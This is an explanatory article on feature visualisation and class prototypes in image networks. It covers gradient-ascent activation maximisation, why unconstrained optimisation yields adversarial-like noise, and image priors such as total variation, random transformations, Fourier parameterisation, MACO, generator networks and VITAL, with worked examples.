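# Feature visualisation and class prototypes in image classifiers and segmentation networks

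## Units, classes and prototypes in image networks

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying trained image-recognition networks. A program starts from an image, usually random noise, and adjusts the pixels until a chosen part of the network responds strongly. A person then judges from the resulting image what that part responds to. When the chosen part is the network's output for a class such as "car", the resulting image is a class prototype. Researchers also make prototypes more simply, by averaging real images of a class or the network's internal activity in response to those images. Researchers developed both methods for classifiers, which name the content of a whole image. Segmentation networks label every pixel and have no single "car" output to maximise, so feature visualisation must be adapted for them.

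### From pixels to activations

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional network passes that grid through a series of layers, each of which outputs another array of numbers. Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, write the size of such an array as h × w × d, for height, width and number of channels. A convolutional layer computes its output with small filters, often three positions wide and three high. At each position, the filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by weights learned in training and adds up the products. The network then applies a simple function to each sum, most often one that replaces negative sums with zero.

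A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so one that responds to a vertical edge at the top left also responds to one at the bottom right. Its outputs over all positions form one channel, or feature map. Each number in that map is the activation of one neuron. "Unit" is a broader term for any part of a network with a measurable activation, such as a neuron, a channel, a combination of channels or a class output.

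Between convolutions, pooling layers shrink the array. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block. Deep layers therefore have few positions, and each of their neurons depends on a large region of the image, called its receptive field. In the three classifiers that Shelhamer, Long and Darrell adapted, the output units have receptive fields 355, 404 and 907 pixels wide. These widths are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a pixel's influence falls off roughly as a Gaussian with distance from the centre of the receptive field, so only a fraction of the field has much effect.

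What the channels respond to also changes with depth. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on the subject, describes the usual progression: edges and simple textures in the first layers, more complex patterns in the middle, objects and parts of objects near the end. From these last activations a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits a₁, a₂, … into probabilities:

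$$p_k = \frac{\exp(a_k)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}$$

If a network with three classes gives "car" a logit of 2, "bus" 1 and "tree" 0, the probability of "car" is about 67%. If the logits for "bus" and "tree" fall to −1 and −2, the probability of "car" rises to about 94%, although its own logit hasn't changed. A high probability can come from evidence against the other classes, so anyone who wants an image of "car" has to decide whether to maximise the logit or the probability.

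Vision transformers compute their logits differently. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and multiply the pixels of each patch by a learned matrix, which gives one vector per patch (768 numbers long in their smallest model). An image of 224 × 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives 196 vectors. The model adds position information to each vector and puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front. The vectors then pass through alternating self-attention layers and small feed-forward networks. Self-attention updates each vector with a mixture of information from all the others, weighted by how well the vectors match. The feed-forward networks process each vector separately. The model computes the logits from the final state of the class token.

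The vocabulary of convolutional networks fits vision transformers only loosely. One number in a patch's vector corresponds to a neuron, and the same number across all patches corresponds to a channel. But the receptive field covers the whole image from the first self-attention layer on. Convolutional networks have neighbourhood structure built into every layer, whereas vision transformers have to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

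### One score per class, or one per class per position

A street scene shows the difference between the two tasks. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) filmed from a car in 50 cities, mostly in Germany. Annotators outlined everything visible in 5,000 of the images, spending more than an hour and a half on each. They used 30 classes, 19 of which are used in the benchmark.

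For one such picture, with parked cars, a row of trees and a pedestrian, a classifier for the 19 classes would return 19 logits, and a high logit for "car" would mean that there is a car somewhere in the picture. A segmentation network returns 19 logits for every position, or about 38 million numbers at the camera's resolution of two megapixels. The grid of logits for one class is its score map, and the network applies the softmax at each pixel separately. Measuring how strongly a segmentation network responds to "car" therefore requires first choosing which positions to count, whereas the classifier gives a single number.

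The simplest way to build a segmentation network is to rework a classifier. A classifier's last layers are usually fully connected, meaning that every output depends on every position of a fixed-size input. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in the first version of the paper on fully convolutional networks, treated such a layer as a convolution whose filter covers the entire input. The rewritten network accepts larger images and returns a grid of scores. AlexNet, a classifier for images of 227 × 227 pixels, gives a 10 × 10 grid for an image of 500 × 500. The grid is coarse, with cells 32 pixels apart, so a distant lamp post in the street scene falls between cells or shares one with the wall behind it. The network interpolates the scores back to full size and recovers some detail through skip connections, which add scores from earlier layers with a finer grid. In the journal version, Shelhamer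 and colleagues tested this on PASCAL VOC 2011, a benchmark with 20 object classes plus background. Two skips raised the mean overlap between predicted and true regions only slightly, from 63.6% to 65.5%, but made the outlines visibly finer.

U-Net extends the same idea. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed it for microscope images, but others have since trained it on street scenes. The encoder repeats two convolutions and a pooling step, each time halving the grid's width and height and doubling the number of channels. The decoder then enlarges the grid in steps. At each step, the network copies the encoder's feature map of matching size and joins it to the enlarged one, and two more convolutions combine them. In the street scene, the deep layers provide evidence that a region belongs to a car, and the copied maps help locate its edge. A final 1 × 1 convolution turns the 64 numbers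 at each position into class logits. Because the copied maps bypass the deep layers, the image affects each pixel's logits through several paths of very different lengths.

DeepLab avoids much of the shrinking. Leaving out a pooling step would by itself make every later filter cover a smaller part of the image, so Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2016), in *DeepLab*, compensate with dilated convolution, which spreads the filter's weights apart. At rate $r$ a filter $k$ positions wide spans $k + (k-1)(r-1)$ positions, so a filter of width 3 spans 5 at rate 2 and 9 at rate 4, with no additional weights. Stacking layers increases the effect. Yu and Koltun (2015), in *Multi-Scale Context Aggregation by Dilated Convolutions*, stack three 3 × 3 layers at rates 1, 2 and 4 and get receptive fields of width 3, 7 and 15, whereas three ordinary layers would reach only 7. DeepLab computes logits every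 8 pixels instead of every 32, so the lamp post is more likely to get its own cells, while the score for a pixel on a car door still depends on the wheels and the road around it. The survey *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) also lists parallel dilated convolutions at several rates and a conditional random field, a statistical model that sharpens the boundaries, as ingredients of the DeepLab family. In the 2016 system that model runs after the network, so an image optimised for DeepLab's logits gives no information about it.

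### Three things called a prototype

The word "prototype" covers three different objects in this literature, and they answer different questions.

A synthesised prototype is an image generated by optimisation to raise a network's score for one class, and it need not resemble that class. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) includes an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" but in which a person sees only high-frequency noise. The image correctly shows an input that raises the classifier's bell pepper score, even though it is useless as a picture of a pepper.

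A mean prototype is an average over many examples, either of their pixels or of the activations they cause, and it shows what the examples have in common. Averaging pixels does not require the network, except perhaps to select the images. An average that describes a collection fairly can still describe its individual members badly. Cordts and colleagues tested a similar idea with labels. They found the most frequent class at each pixel position across the Cityscapes training images and used that one map as the prediction for every test image. It scored roughly 10% on the overlap measure. Street scenes share a layout, but evidently little of it holds at the level of single pixels. Averaging can also be combined with optimisation, by using an average of training photographs as the starting image.

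In the third sense, a prototype is a vector, a list of numbers stored inside the network. Some networks compare an image's features with a set of these vectors and base the prediction on the similarities. The question is then which stored vectors a prediction relied on. Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond*, count only a few such segmentation networks. Because a prototype vector is part of the network's computation, changing it can change the predictions. The other two kinds of prototype are pictures that someone makes from outside the network, which works the same without them.

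### Visualisation and attribution

Feature visualisation concerns what a unit responds to in general, whereas attribution concerns which pixels of a given image mattered for the output. Schorr, Goodarzi and colleagues (2021) call the first kind of result global and the second local in their paper on *Neuroscope*, a software toolbox for classifiers and segmentation networks. The terminology is not settled, and some older papers use "feature visualisation" for what is now called attribution.

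Gipiškis and colleagues describe a street scene in which an attribution method showed that a U-Net had labelled pixels as sky mainly because of the trees nearby. That finding applies only to that photograph. Optimising an image for the "sky" logits would test whether foliage raises the score for sky independently of any particular photograph, and neither result would imply the other.

An alternative to generating an image is to collect the real photographs that activate a unit most. But objects often appear together in photographs. If the top images for a channel all contain a dog and a tennis ball, it is unclear whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or the combination. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give this as the main reason to optimise an image instead, because optimisation can separate what causes an activation from what merely appears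 alongside it. However, optimisation tends to produce one extreme example, whereas a search through photographs finds more variety.

Both methods assume that the chosen unit represents something coherent, but often it does not. Olah and his co-authors found a unit that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. One response is to study directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of channels, though random directions are interpretable less often than single channels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, so it can replace a channel as the unit for feature visualisation.

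### From 2009 to 2017

The idea has a forerunner in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from a cat's visual cortex while showing it many images, and found a cell that fired for edges of a certain orientation. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others replaced the search through images with optimisation and named the method activation maximisation. According to Gipiškis and colleagues, they first worked on restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn without labels. In 2013 Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman applied the method to the class scores of convolutional classifiers, and in the same paper introduced an early form of attribution by gradients. Also in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, tiny changes to a photograph that alter its predicted class. These are closely related to the noise that unconstrained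 optimisation produces, and much of the work that followed tried to remove that noise. In 2015 Aravindh Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, and Alexander Mordvintsev's group at Google shifted the image at random between steps and made the method famous as DeepDream. In 2016 Anh Nguyen and co-workers used a generator network to produce the image. In 2017 Olah and colleagues arranged all of these approaches on one scale, from no constraint to real photographs, in an article that did much to popularise the method across the layers of a network. Nearly all of this work was on classifiers, and the first articles on explaining segmentation networks appeared only in the late 2010s.

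## Making an image by gradient ascent

Most methods from 2009 to 2017 run the same loop and differ mainly in how they keep noise out of the image. The loop resembles training, except that it adjusts the image and keeps the weights fixed.

### The loop

Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives the image x.

1. Take a trained network and freeze its weights.
2. Fill an image with random pixel values.
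3. Run the image through the network and record f(x).
4. Compute the gradient of f with respect to the pixels. It holds one number for each colour value in the image, namely the rate at which f rises as that value rises.
5. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image and go back to step 3.

Step 4 uses back-propagation, which also computes the gradients in training. It works backwards from the unit, layer by layer, and gives the derivatives for all the pixels in a single pass.

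With nothing to hold them back, the pixel values can grow without limit. Most versions therefore subtract a penalty R(x), which is large for unwanted images, with a weight λ:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; f(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The update in step 5 then becomes, with step size η,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\bigl(\nabla f(x_t) - \lambda \nabla R(x_t)\bigr)$$

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, fixed the image's length instead of using a penalty. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and after every step they rescaled the image to the average length of the images in their dataset. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the squared length as R(x) for a classifier with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They started from an image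 of zeros instead of noise, and for their network zeros represented the average training photograph.

*CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a student project from 2021, implements a basic version of the method. It starts from a random 300 × 300 pixel image and maximises the average activation of one channel in VGG-19, a standard classifier. It divides each gradient by its standard deviation, so that the step size has a comparable effect for every unit, takes ten steps of 0.1 and clips the pixels to the valid range. This takes about a minute on a laptop. More careful work uses more steps. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) take 1,000 in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, and Olah and colleagues take 2,560 in *Feature Visualization*, using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable.

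### A unit with two inputs

In the simplest case, suppose a unit has two inputs and computes w·x with w = (3, 4), that is, 3x₁ + 4x₂. The highest-scoring input of length at most 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which is w shrunk to length 1. It scores 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

The update rule converges to the same point. With the squared length as the penalty and λ = 2.5, the gradient of the objective is w − 5x. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the rule gives (0.3, 0.4), then (0.45, 0.6), then (0.525, 0.7), and each step halves the remaining distance to (0.6, 0.8). Without the penalty, every step would add (0.3, 0.4) for ever. Erhan and colleagues note that for any unit in the first layer of a network, the optimised image is likewise the unit's own filter, up to a scale factor.

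The result shows the direction in which the unit's activation rises fastest, and it need not resemble a typical input. If every input in the training data had a second number close to zero, like (1, 0), which scores 3, the optimised input (0.6, 0.8) would still have a larger second number than first, because the unit gives the second number more weight. This input describes the unit correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a typical example of the data.

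The best input also depends on the kind of limit. If each number can be at most 1 in size and the overall length is not limited, the best input is (1, 1), with a score of 7. Its two numbers are equal, so it doesn't show that one weight is larger than the other.

### Which activation to maximise

The loop works for any f that has a gradient. For a single neuron in a convolutional layer, the gradient is zero outside the receptive field, so the rest of the image keeps its starting values unless a penalty changes them. For a channel, f is usually the average of its values over all positions, so the pattern tends to repeat across the image. *Feature Visualization* uses channel targets for most of its pictures. In a vision transformer, Zhu and Cangelosi likewise combine the values of one channel across all the patches.

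For a direction in activation space, the objective is f(x) = v·a(x), where a(x) is the list of channel activations and v is the list of weights. A single channel is the special case where one entry of v is 1 and the rest are 0. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a sum over several neurons, chosen because they contributed to a particular prediction. *SALVE* (2025) uses a feature of a sparse autoencoder. Both can use the same algorithm, because back-propagation also works through a sum or an extra layer.

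For a class prototype, the choice is between the logit and the probability. Take a classifier with two classes whose logits are both 5, so that each class has a probability of 0.5. Raising the target's logit to 8 gives

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + e^5} \approx 0.95$$

and lowering the rival's logit to 2 gives

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^2} \approx 0.95$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, so an image can reach 95% "car" by lowering the rival's logit, without adding any feature of a car. At (5, 5), a small rise in the target's logit changes the probability by the same amount as an equal fall in the rival's, so the gradient does not favour raising the target's logit.

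Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit for this reason. They also tried the probability, but the results were less visually distinct. Olah and colleagues got better pictures from logits too, but they weren't sure that the usual reason was the right one. The softmax may just be hard to optimise. The gradient of a class probability includes the probability as a factor, so if a noise image gives the class a probability of 0.1%, the gradient starts out about a thousand times weaker. Working with the logarithm of the probability removes that factor. Olah and colleagues tried a reformulation of this kind, and it seemed no better than the raw probability. That counts somewhat against the second explanation, although an optimiser such as Adam rescales weak gradients anyway, so the reformulation may have had little effect.

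Optimising the class probability instead of the logit can also be useful, because it favours features that distinguish the class from similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" logit is likely to raise the "impala" logit as well, sometimes above the hartebeest logit, because the two antelopes look alike. Two prototypes of the same class can differ only because one was optimised for the logit and the other for the probability, so a published prototype is hard to interpret without knowing which was used.

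### Why plain ascent gives noise

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used gradient ascent to make images to which AlexNet assigned a class probability of 99.99%. Most of the images were unrecognisable. The network's median confidence was lower, at 86.7%, for the real validation photographs that it classified correctly.

Arithmetic explains a good part of this. Consider a linear score for an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, which has 150,528 inputs, and let the weights have an average size of 0.01. Shift every input by 0.01, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift adds only about 0.0001 to the score, but together they add

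$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 15$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and a person would hardly notice it. Yet adding 15 to one logit, with the others unchanged, raises that class's probability from 0.1% to more than 99.9%. The small shifts add up to such a large change because each has the sign that raises the logit. If the 150,528 shifts had random signs, they would nearly cancel, and the logit would typically move by about 0.04.

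*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of this argument. With n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε can raise the score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though each shift stays the same size. The best shift for each input is ε times the sign of its weight, the many-pixel counterpart of the answer (1, 1) above. The resulting pattern of signs seldom looks like anything recognisable. In the paper, a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. Adding the best perturbation to the test images, at ε = 0.25, raised the error rate to 99%, although the perturbation had no visible connection with either digit.

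In a deep network, the gradient at the current image takes the place of the fixed weights. One step along the signs of that gradient, with ε = 0.007, changed how GoogLeNet labelled a photograph. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, and the method that makes it is nearly the loop described above. Stopping the ascent early leaves a photograph with the wrong label. If the ascent starts from noise, the result is noise that the classifier labels confidently. Goodfellow and colleagues produced such images with one gradient step from random noise, using a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. A single attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, and 24.7% for "airplane", the hardest class.

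In the 2014 paper, Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem geometrically. A classifier divides the space of possible images among its classes, and photographs fill only a tiny part of that space. The region labelled "lion" can be far larger than the set of lion photographs, so an image deep inside that region can get a very high score without being near any lion photograph.

The network's architecture also adds texture to the image. Max pooling passes the gradient back only to the position with the largest value in each block, and convolutions that skip positions leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues suspect that these operations are an important source of the fine patterns, but say they don't fully understand why the patterns form.

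There is also evidence against the linear account of adversarial examples. Networks of the usual kind are piecewise linear, so they behave like a different linear function in each of many small regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a photograph and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This contradicts the theory's assumption that the network is simply linear around the photograph. The idea that many small effects add up can probably still hold, because it only requires the gradient to keep roughly the same direction.

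It is still not known why adversarial perturbations look like noise. A newer proposal involves superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that a perturbation looks like noise because it affects many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target. If so, training a network to resist adversarial examples should reduce the overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that it doesn't always, and that the effect depends on how complex the task is relative to the size of the network.

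The evidence linking the noise to adversarial examples is firmer. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) compares standard networks with networks trained to withstand adversarial changes. Gradient ascent with no penalty or clean-up produced easily recognisable features on the robust networks but often failed on the standard ones. The procedure was the same for both, so much of the noise must come from what a standard network has learned. However, most networks that people want to study are standard, and the usual remedy for these is to constrain the image.

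### Starting points and diversity

For a deep network, f has many local peaks, and gradient ascent stops at whichever one it climbs, so the result could depend on the starting image. Erhan and colleagues tested this with nine random starts per unit, in small networks trained on handwritten digits or on patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with nearly the same activation. Five years later, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found more variety in images made for AlexNet's class outputs. They started from the average ImageNet photograph plus very faint noise, and different draws of the noise led to different peaks. According to the 2019 survey, however, different starts commonly give similar results. The effect of the starting image evidently varies with the network and the unit, and measuring it takes more than one run.

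Even when runs agree, the resulting image can mislead. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with complex cells, a type of neuron in the visual cortex. A complex cell responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. In a realistic model of such a cell, the response stays above 80% of its maximum for every position of the bands, but is slightly higher at one position than at the rest. Four of six ascent runs from random starts ended at that position. The image they produced did maximise the response, but it didn't show the cell's main property, which is that it responds wherever the bands fall.

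Their remedy is to optimise a batch of images together and reward differences between them:

$$\sum_i f(x_i) + \mu \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

Here μ sets the weight of the diversity term, and d is the distance between the activations that two images cause in the layer before the unit. The full objective also has a term that favours natural-looking images. The diversity term uses the minimum distance because the optimiser could maximise the average by putting half the images at one stripe position and half at the opposite one, which would produce only two distinct pictures. The target has to be a single neuron because an image optimised for a whole channel repeats the pattern at every position, so it can't show whether one neuron tolerates a shift.

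The method at least doubled the minimum distance between images for 256 units in an early layer of VGG-19, and increased it up to a hundredfold for some of them, while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum. The images varied much less for units in the same architecture with random weights, so VGG-19 must have acquired its tolerance for variation in training. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, at any position or angle. A single optimised image would have shown one grid, and a viewer could easily have thought its angle mattered to the unit's response.

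Olah and colleagues use a different measure of similarity. For each image, they record how strongly every pair of channels is active together, ignoring position, and they penalise images with similar records. One of their units at first seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, because the optimised image had eyes and downward curves. With this penalty, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur. The photographs that activated it most supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour.

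Other ways to get varied images include adding noise at every step and maximising a second unit alongside the first. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) shows how much a single image can leave out. Its ten pictures for the "bell pepper" output include a lone red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant.

A diversity term can also create differences that have nothing to do with the unit. Olah and colleagues saw details such as eyes appear only because the images had to differ. The term's weight is also hard to choose, because the images stay alike if it is too low and are spoiled if it is too high. Cadena and colleagues use the largest weight that keeps the average activation above 90% of the maximum, but they chose 90% by looking at the images.

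## Constraints that keep the image recognisable

An image prior is any constraint that pushes the optimised image to look like a photograph. Some priors subtract a penalty from the objective, some change which numbers the program adjusts, and the strongest use a second network, trained on photographs, to produce the image.

All of these priors have the same drawback. If a detail hardly affects the unit's activation, the prior determines what that detail looks like. A stronger prior determines more of the image and makes it clearer, but it also makes it harder to tell which details come from the network under study.

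### Penalties on pixels

Simonyan and colleagues penalised the squared length of the image, which doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. Shuffling a photograph's pixels leaves its length unchanged, so this penalty limits contrast but doesn't favour a photograph over noise made of the same pixels.

Total variation compares each pixel with its neighbours. In its simplest form, for brightness $x_{i,j}$ at row i and column j, it is

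$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \bigl( |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}| \bigr)$$

The pixel rows 0 0 0 1 1 1 and 0 1 0 1 0 1 both have a squared length of 3. The first has a single edge and a total variation of 1, while the second alternates and has a total variation of 5. When total variation is penalised, an optimiser will keep the alternating row only if it raises the activation by more than the extra penalty.

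If total variation sums the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, a sharp edge and a smooth ramp from 0 to 1 both have a total variation of 1, so the penalty does not favour blurred edges over sharp ones. Some versions square the differences. The sharp edge then still has a penalty of 1, but a ramp in five steps of 0.2 has a penalty of only 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, so the optimiser tends to soften edges. Both versions penalise fur, mesh and other fine textures, which is a problem if the unit responds to those textures.

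Another early remedy was to blur the image after every step. *Feature Visualization* points out that this amounts to a squared penalty on each spatial frequency, weighted towards higher frequencies, and that it removes real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges somewhat better.

### Random shifts, rotations and rescalings

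Instead of penalising the image, the program can transform it at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive the transformation keep growing. The objective becomes an average over transformations τ:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[f(\tau(x))\bigr]$$

For most of their pictures, Olah and his co-authors padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and then cropped off the padding.

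This works for a linear score because the noise relies on each pixel's change matching the sign of its weight. Shifting the image by one pixel puts most of the changes on the wrong weights, so their effects nearly cancel. A dog's ear still looks like a dog's ear after the same shift. In a convolutional network, the same filters apply at every position, so a shift disrupts the noise less. It should mainly disrupt patterns tied to the grid of a pooling layer, which is where Olah and his co-authors suspected much of the noise came from. Rotation and rescaling also disrupt patterns that a shift would leave intact.

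This prior adds little content of its own, but if a unit depends on exact alignment or very fine detail, the optimised image will make the unit look more tolerant than it is.

### Fixing the frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, a direction, a magnitude (its contrast) and a phase (where its bright bands fall). In photographs, the low frequencies, which make up broad areas of light and dark, have most of the magnitude.

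In 2017 Olah and his co-authors adjusted the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels. Suppose the program stores a number z for each wave and multiplies it by a fixed weight w to get the wave's coefficient u. The gradient for z is w times the gradient for u, and any change in z is multiplied by w again to give the change in u, so u changes w² times as fast as it would in ordinary gradient ascent. With w = 10 for a broad wave and w = 1 for a fine one, the broad wave gains a hundredfold speed advantage, which the Adam optimiser reduces to roughly tenfold. They also decorrelated the colour channels, because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

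Running the ascent in Fourier space doesn't change which image scores highest, but it changes the path the ascent takes and which local peak it reaches. Olah and his co-authors weren't sure whether to call this a prior. Ordinary ascent kept improving when they gave it exponentially more steps, which suggests that the Fourier version is merely faster. But the Fourier version still reduced the fine patterns when every other constraint was switched off.

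The method worked well on GoogLeNet but works much less well on later networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG. They suspect that the weights only delay the build-up of high frequencies, which eventually appear in the images from very deep models.

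Their own method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), makes that impossible. It sets the magnitude r of every wave to its average over a set of photographs such as ImageNet and optimises only the phases φ:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[f\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into an image. The method optimises the phases because, in psychophysical experiments, people recognise objects mainly by phase. It has no penalty weight λ to tune and keeps only two transformations: faint random noise and random crops that cover a quarter of the image on average.

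Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the amount of contrast at every frequency, so the image has to include that contrast even if it does nothing to activate the unit. MACO can hide some of the surplus with a transparency mask, which averages the gradients at each pixel over the whole run and fades out the regions where they were small. MACO also can't produce the best image for a unit that responds most strongly to an unusual spectrum, such as that of a fine regular mesh. Fel and colleagues accept that an informative picture may sometimes have to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

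MACO was tested on two vision transformers (ViT and FlexiViT) and a deep convolutional network (ResNetV2). Six other classifiers then classified 500 class images made from each network. On images made from ResNetV2, their accuracy was 82% to 97% with MACO, against 20% to 64% with the Fourier method of 2017. On images made from ViT, it was 48% to 84% with MACO and 25% to 62% with the Fourier method. MACO clearly helps on transformers, but less than on ResNetV2.

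Fel and colleagues also removed the parts of MACO one by one on FlexiViT. They measured realism by FID, a distance between the features of the generated images and those of real photographs, where lower is better.

| Method on FlexiViT | Logit reached | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 5.12 | 211.0 |
| MACO without mask, crops and noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Fourier method with transformations | 3.22 | 259.0 |
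| Fourier method without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 |

The images that look more like photographs reach less than half the logit of the unconstrained ones. The table suggests that fixing the magnitudes does little by itself. Without transformations, MACO and the Fourier method score about the same, and MACO does better only when the crops and noise are added.

### Generator networks

The constraints so far describe a few simple properties of photographs. A generator network learns many more from examples. It takes a list of numbers, called a code, and outputs an image. In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched for the best code y instead of the best pixels:

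$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; f(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert$$

G is the generator, and its weights stay fixed. The gradient runs from the unit back through the image and the generator to the code, so the search is limited to images the generator can produce.

Their generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations, or code, in one layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Codes from convolutional layers gave highly repeated fragments, whereas codes from the first fully connected layer gave coherent objects. They also kept each number in the code within a range based on its values for real photographs, which improved the images substantially. The results looked far more like photographs than those from earlier methods.

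The generator's pictures were best for CaffeNet, the network it was matched to. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, either because the generator no longer matched the network or because gradients pass less well through deeper networks. The generator also drew the faces of people and animals badly, so a smeared face may be due more to the generator than to the unit.

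Nguyen and his co-authors tested how much the generator contributes to the images. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 copies of those classes with altered photographs. They rearranged the quarters of each photograph for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second and blurred the photographs for the third. With the same generator as before, the images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail respectively. The generator evidently doesn't force normal layout, colour and sharpness onto every image.

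That is good evidence about broad properties of the picture, but weaker evidence about which objects belong together. The paper argues that if a synthesised image for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But the generator learned from the same kind of photographs, in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it could have supplied the grass. None of the three altered datasets separates mowers from lawns.

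The authors' choice of settings also favoured clear pictures. They tried random combinations of penalty weight, step size and number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

### Matching real photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, avoid a generator because its contribution is so hard to separate from the network's. They also give up maximising the activation. Their method makes an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs:

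1. Choose reference images. For a class these are 50 random training photographs, and for an inner unit they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.
2. Record the activations of every channel in the chosen layers.
3. Sort each channel's activations by size, separately for each reference image, and average the sorted lists.
4. Sort the activations of the generated image in the same way, pair them with the averaged list by rank, and adjust the pixels to reduce the mean squared difference.

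Suppose a channel has four positions. One photograph gives the activations 0, 0, 4, 0 and another gives 2, 0, 0, 2. Sorted, they are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 0, 0, 2, 2, which average to 0, 0, 1, 3. If the generated image has 5, 1, 4, 0, its largest value gets the target 3, the next largest gets 1 and the other two get 0. The loss is (2² + 1² + 3² + 0²)/4 = 3.5. Most of it comes from the value 4, because the photographs seldom activate the channel strongly in two places. The method thus discourages the repeated patterns that maximisation produces.

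However, the sorting discards position, so an image with the right amount of eye and fur in the wrong places can still score well. The supplement to *VITAL* attributes lost local detail, and the unrealistic structure in images of a Persian cat and a husky, to the matching.

Matching also copies whatever the reference images have in common, whether or not the unit depends on it. If a unit detects beaks and most of its reference patches contain grass, the method would draw grass. For inner units, the method therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards through the network, dividing the unit's activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it.

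For class outputs, they usually leave out the relevance scores. The image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spores when the scores were included, but showed more of the mushroom, including the stem, when they were left out. The fuller image is easier to recognise, but they acknowledge that it is less faithful to how the network classifies.

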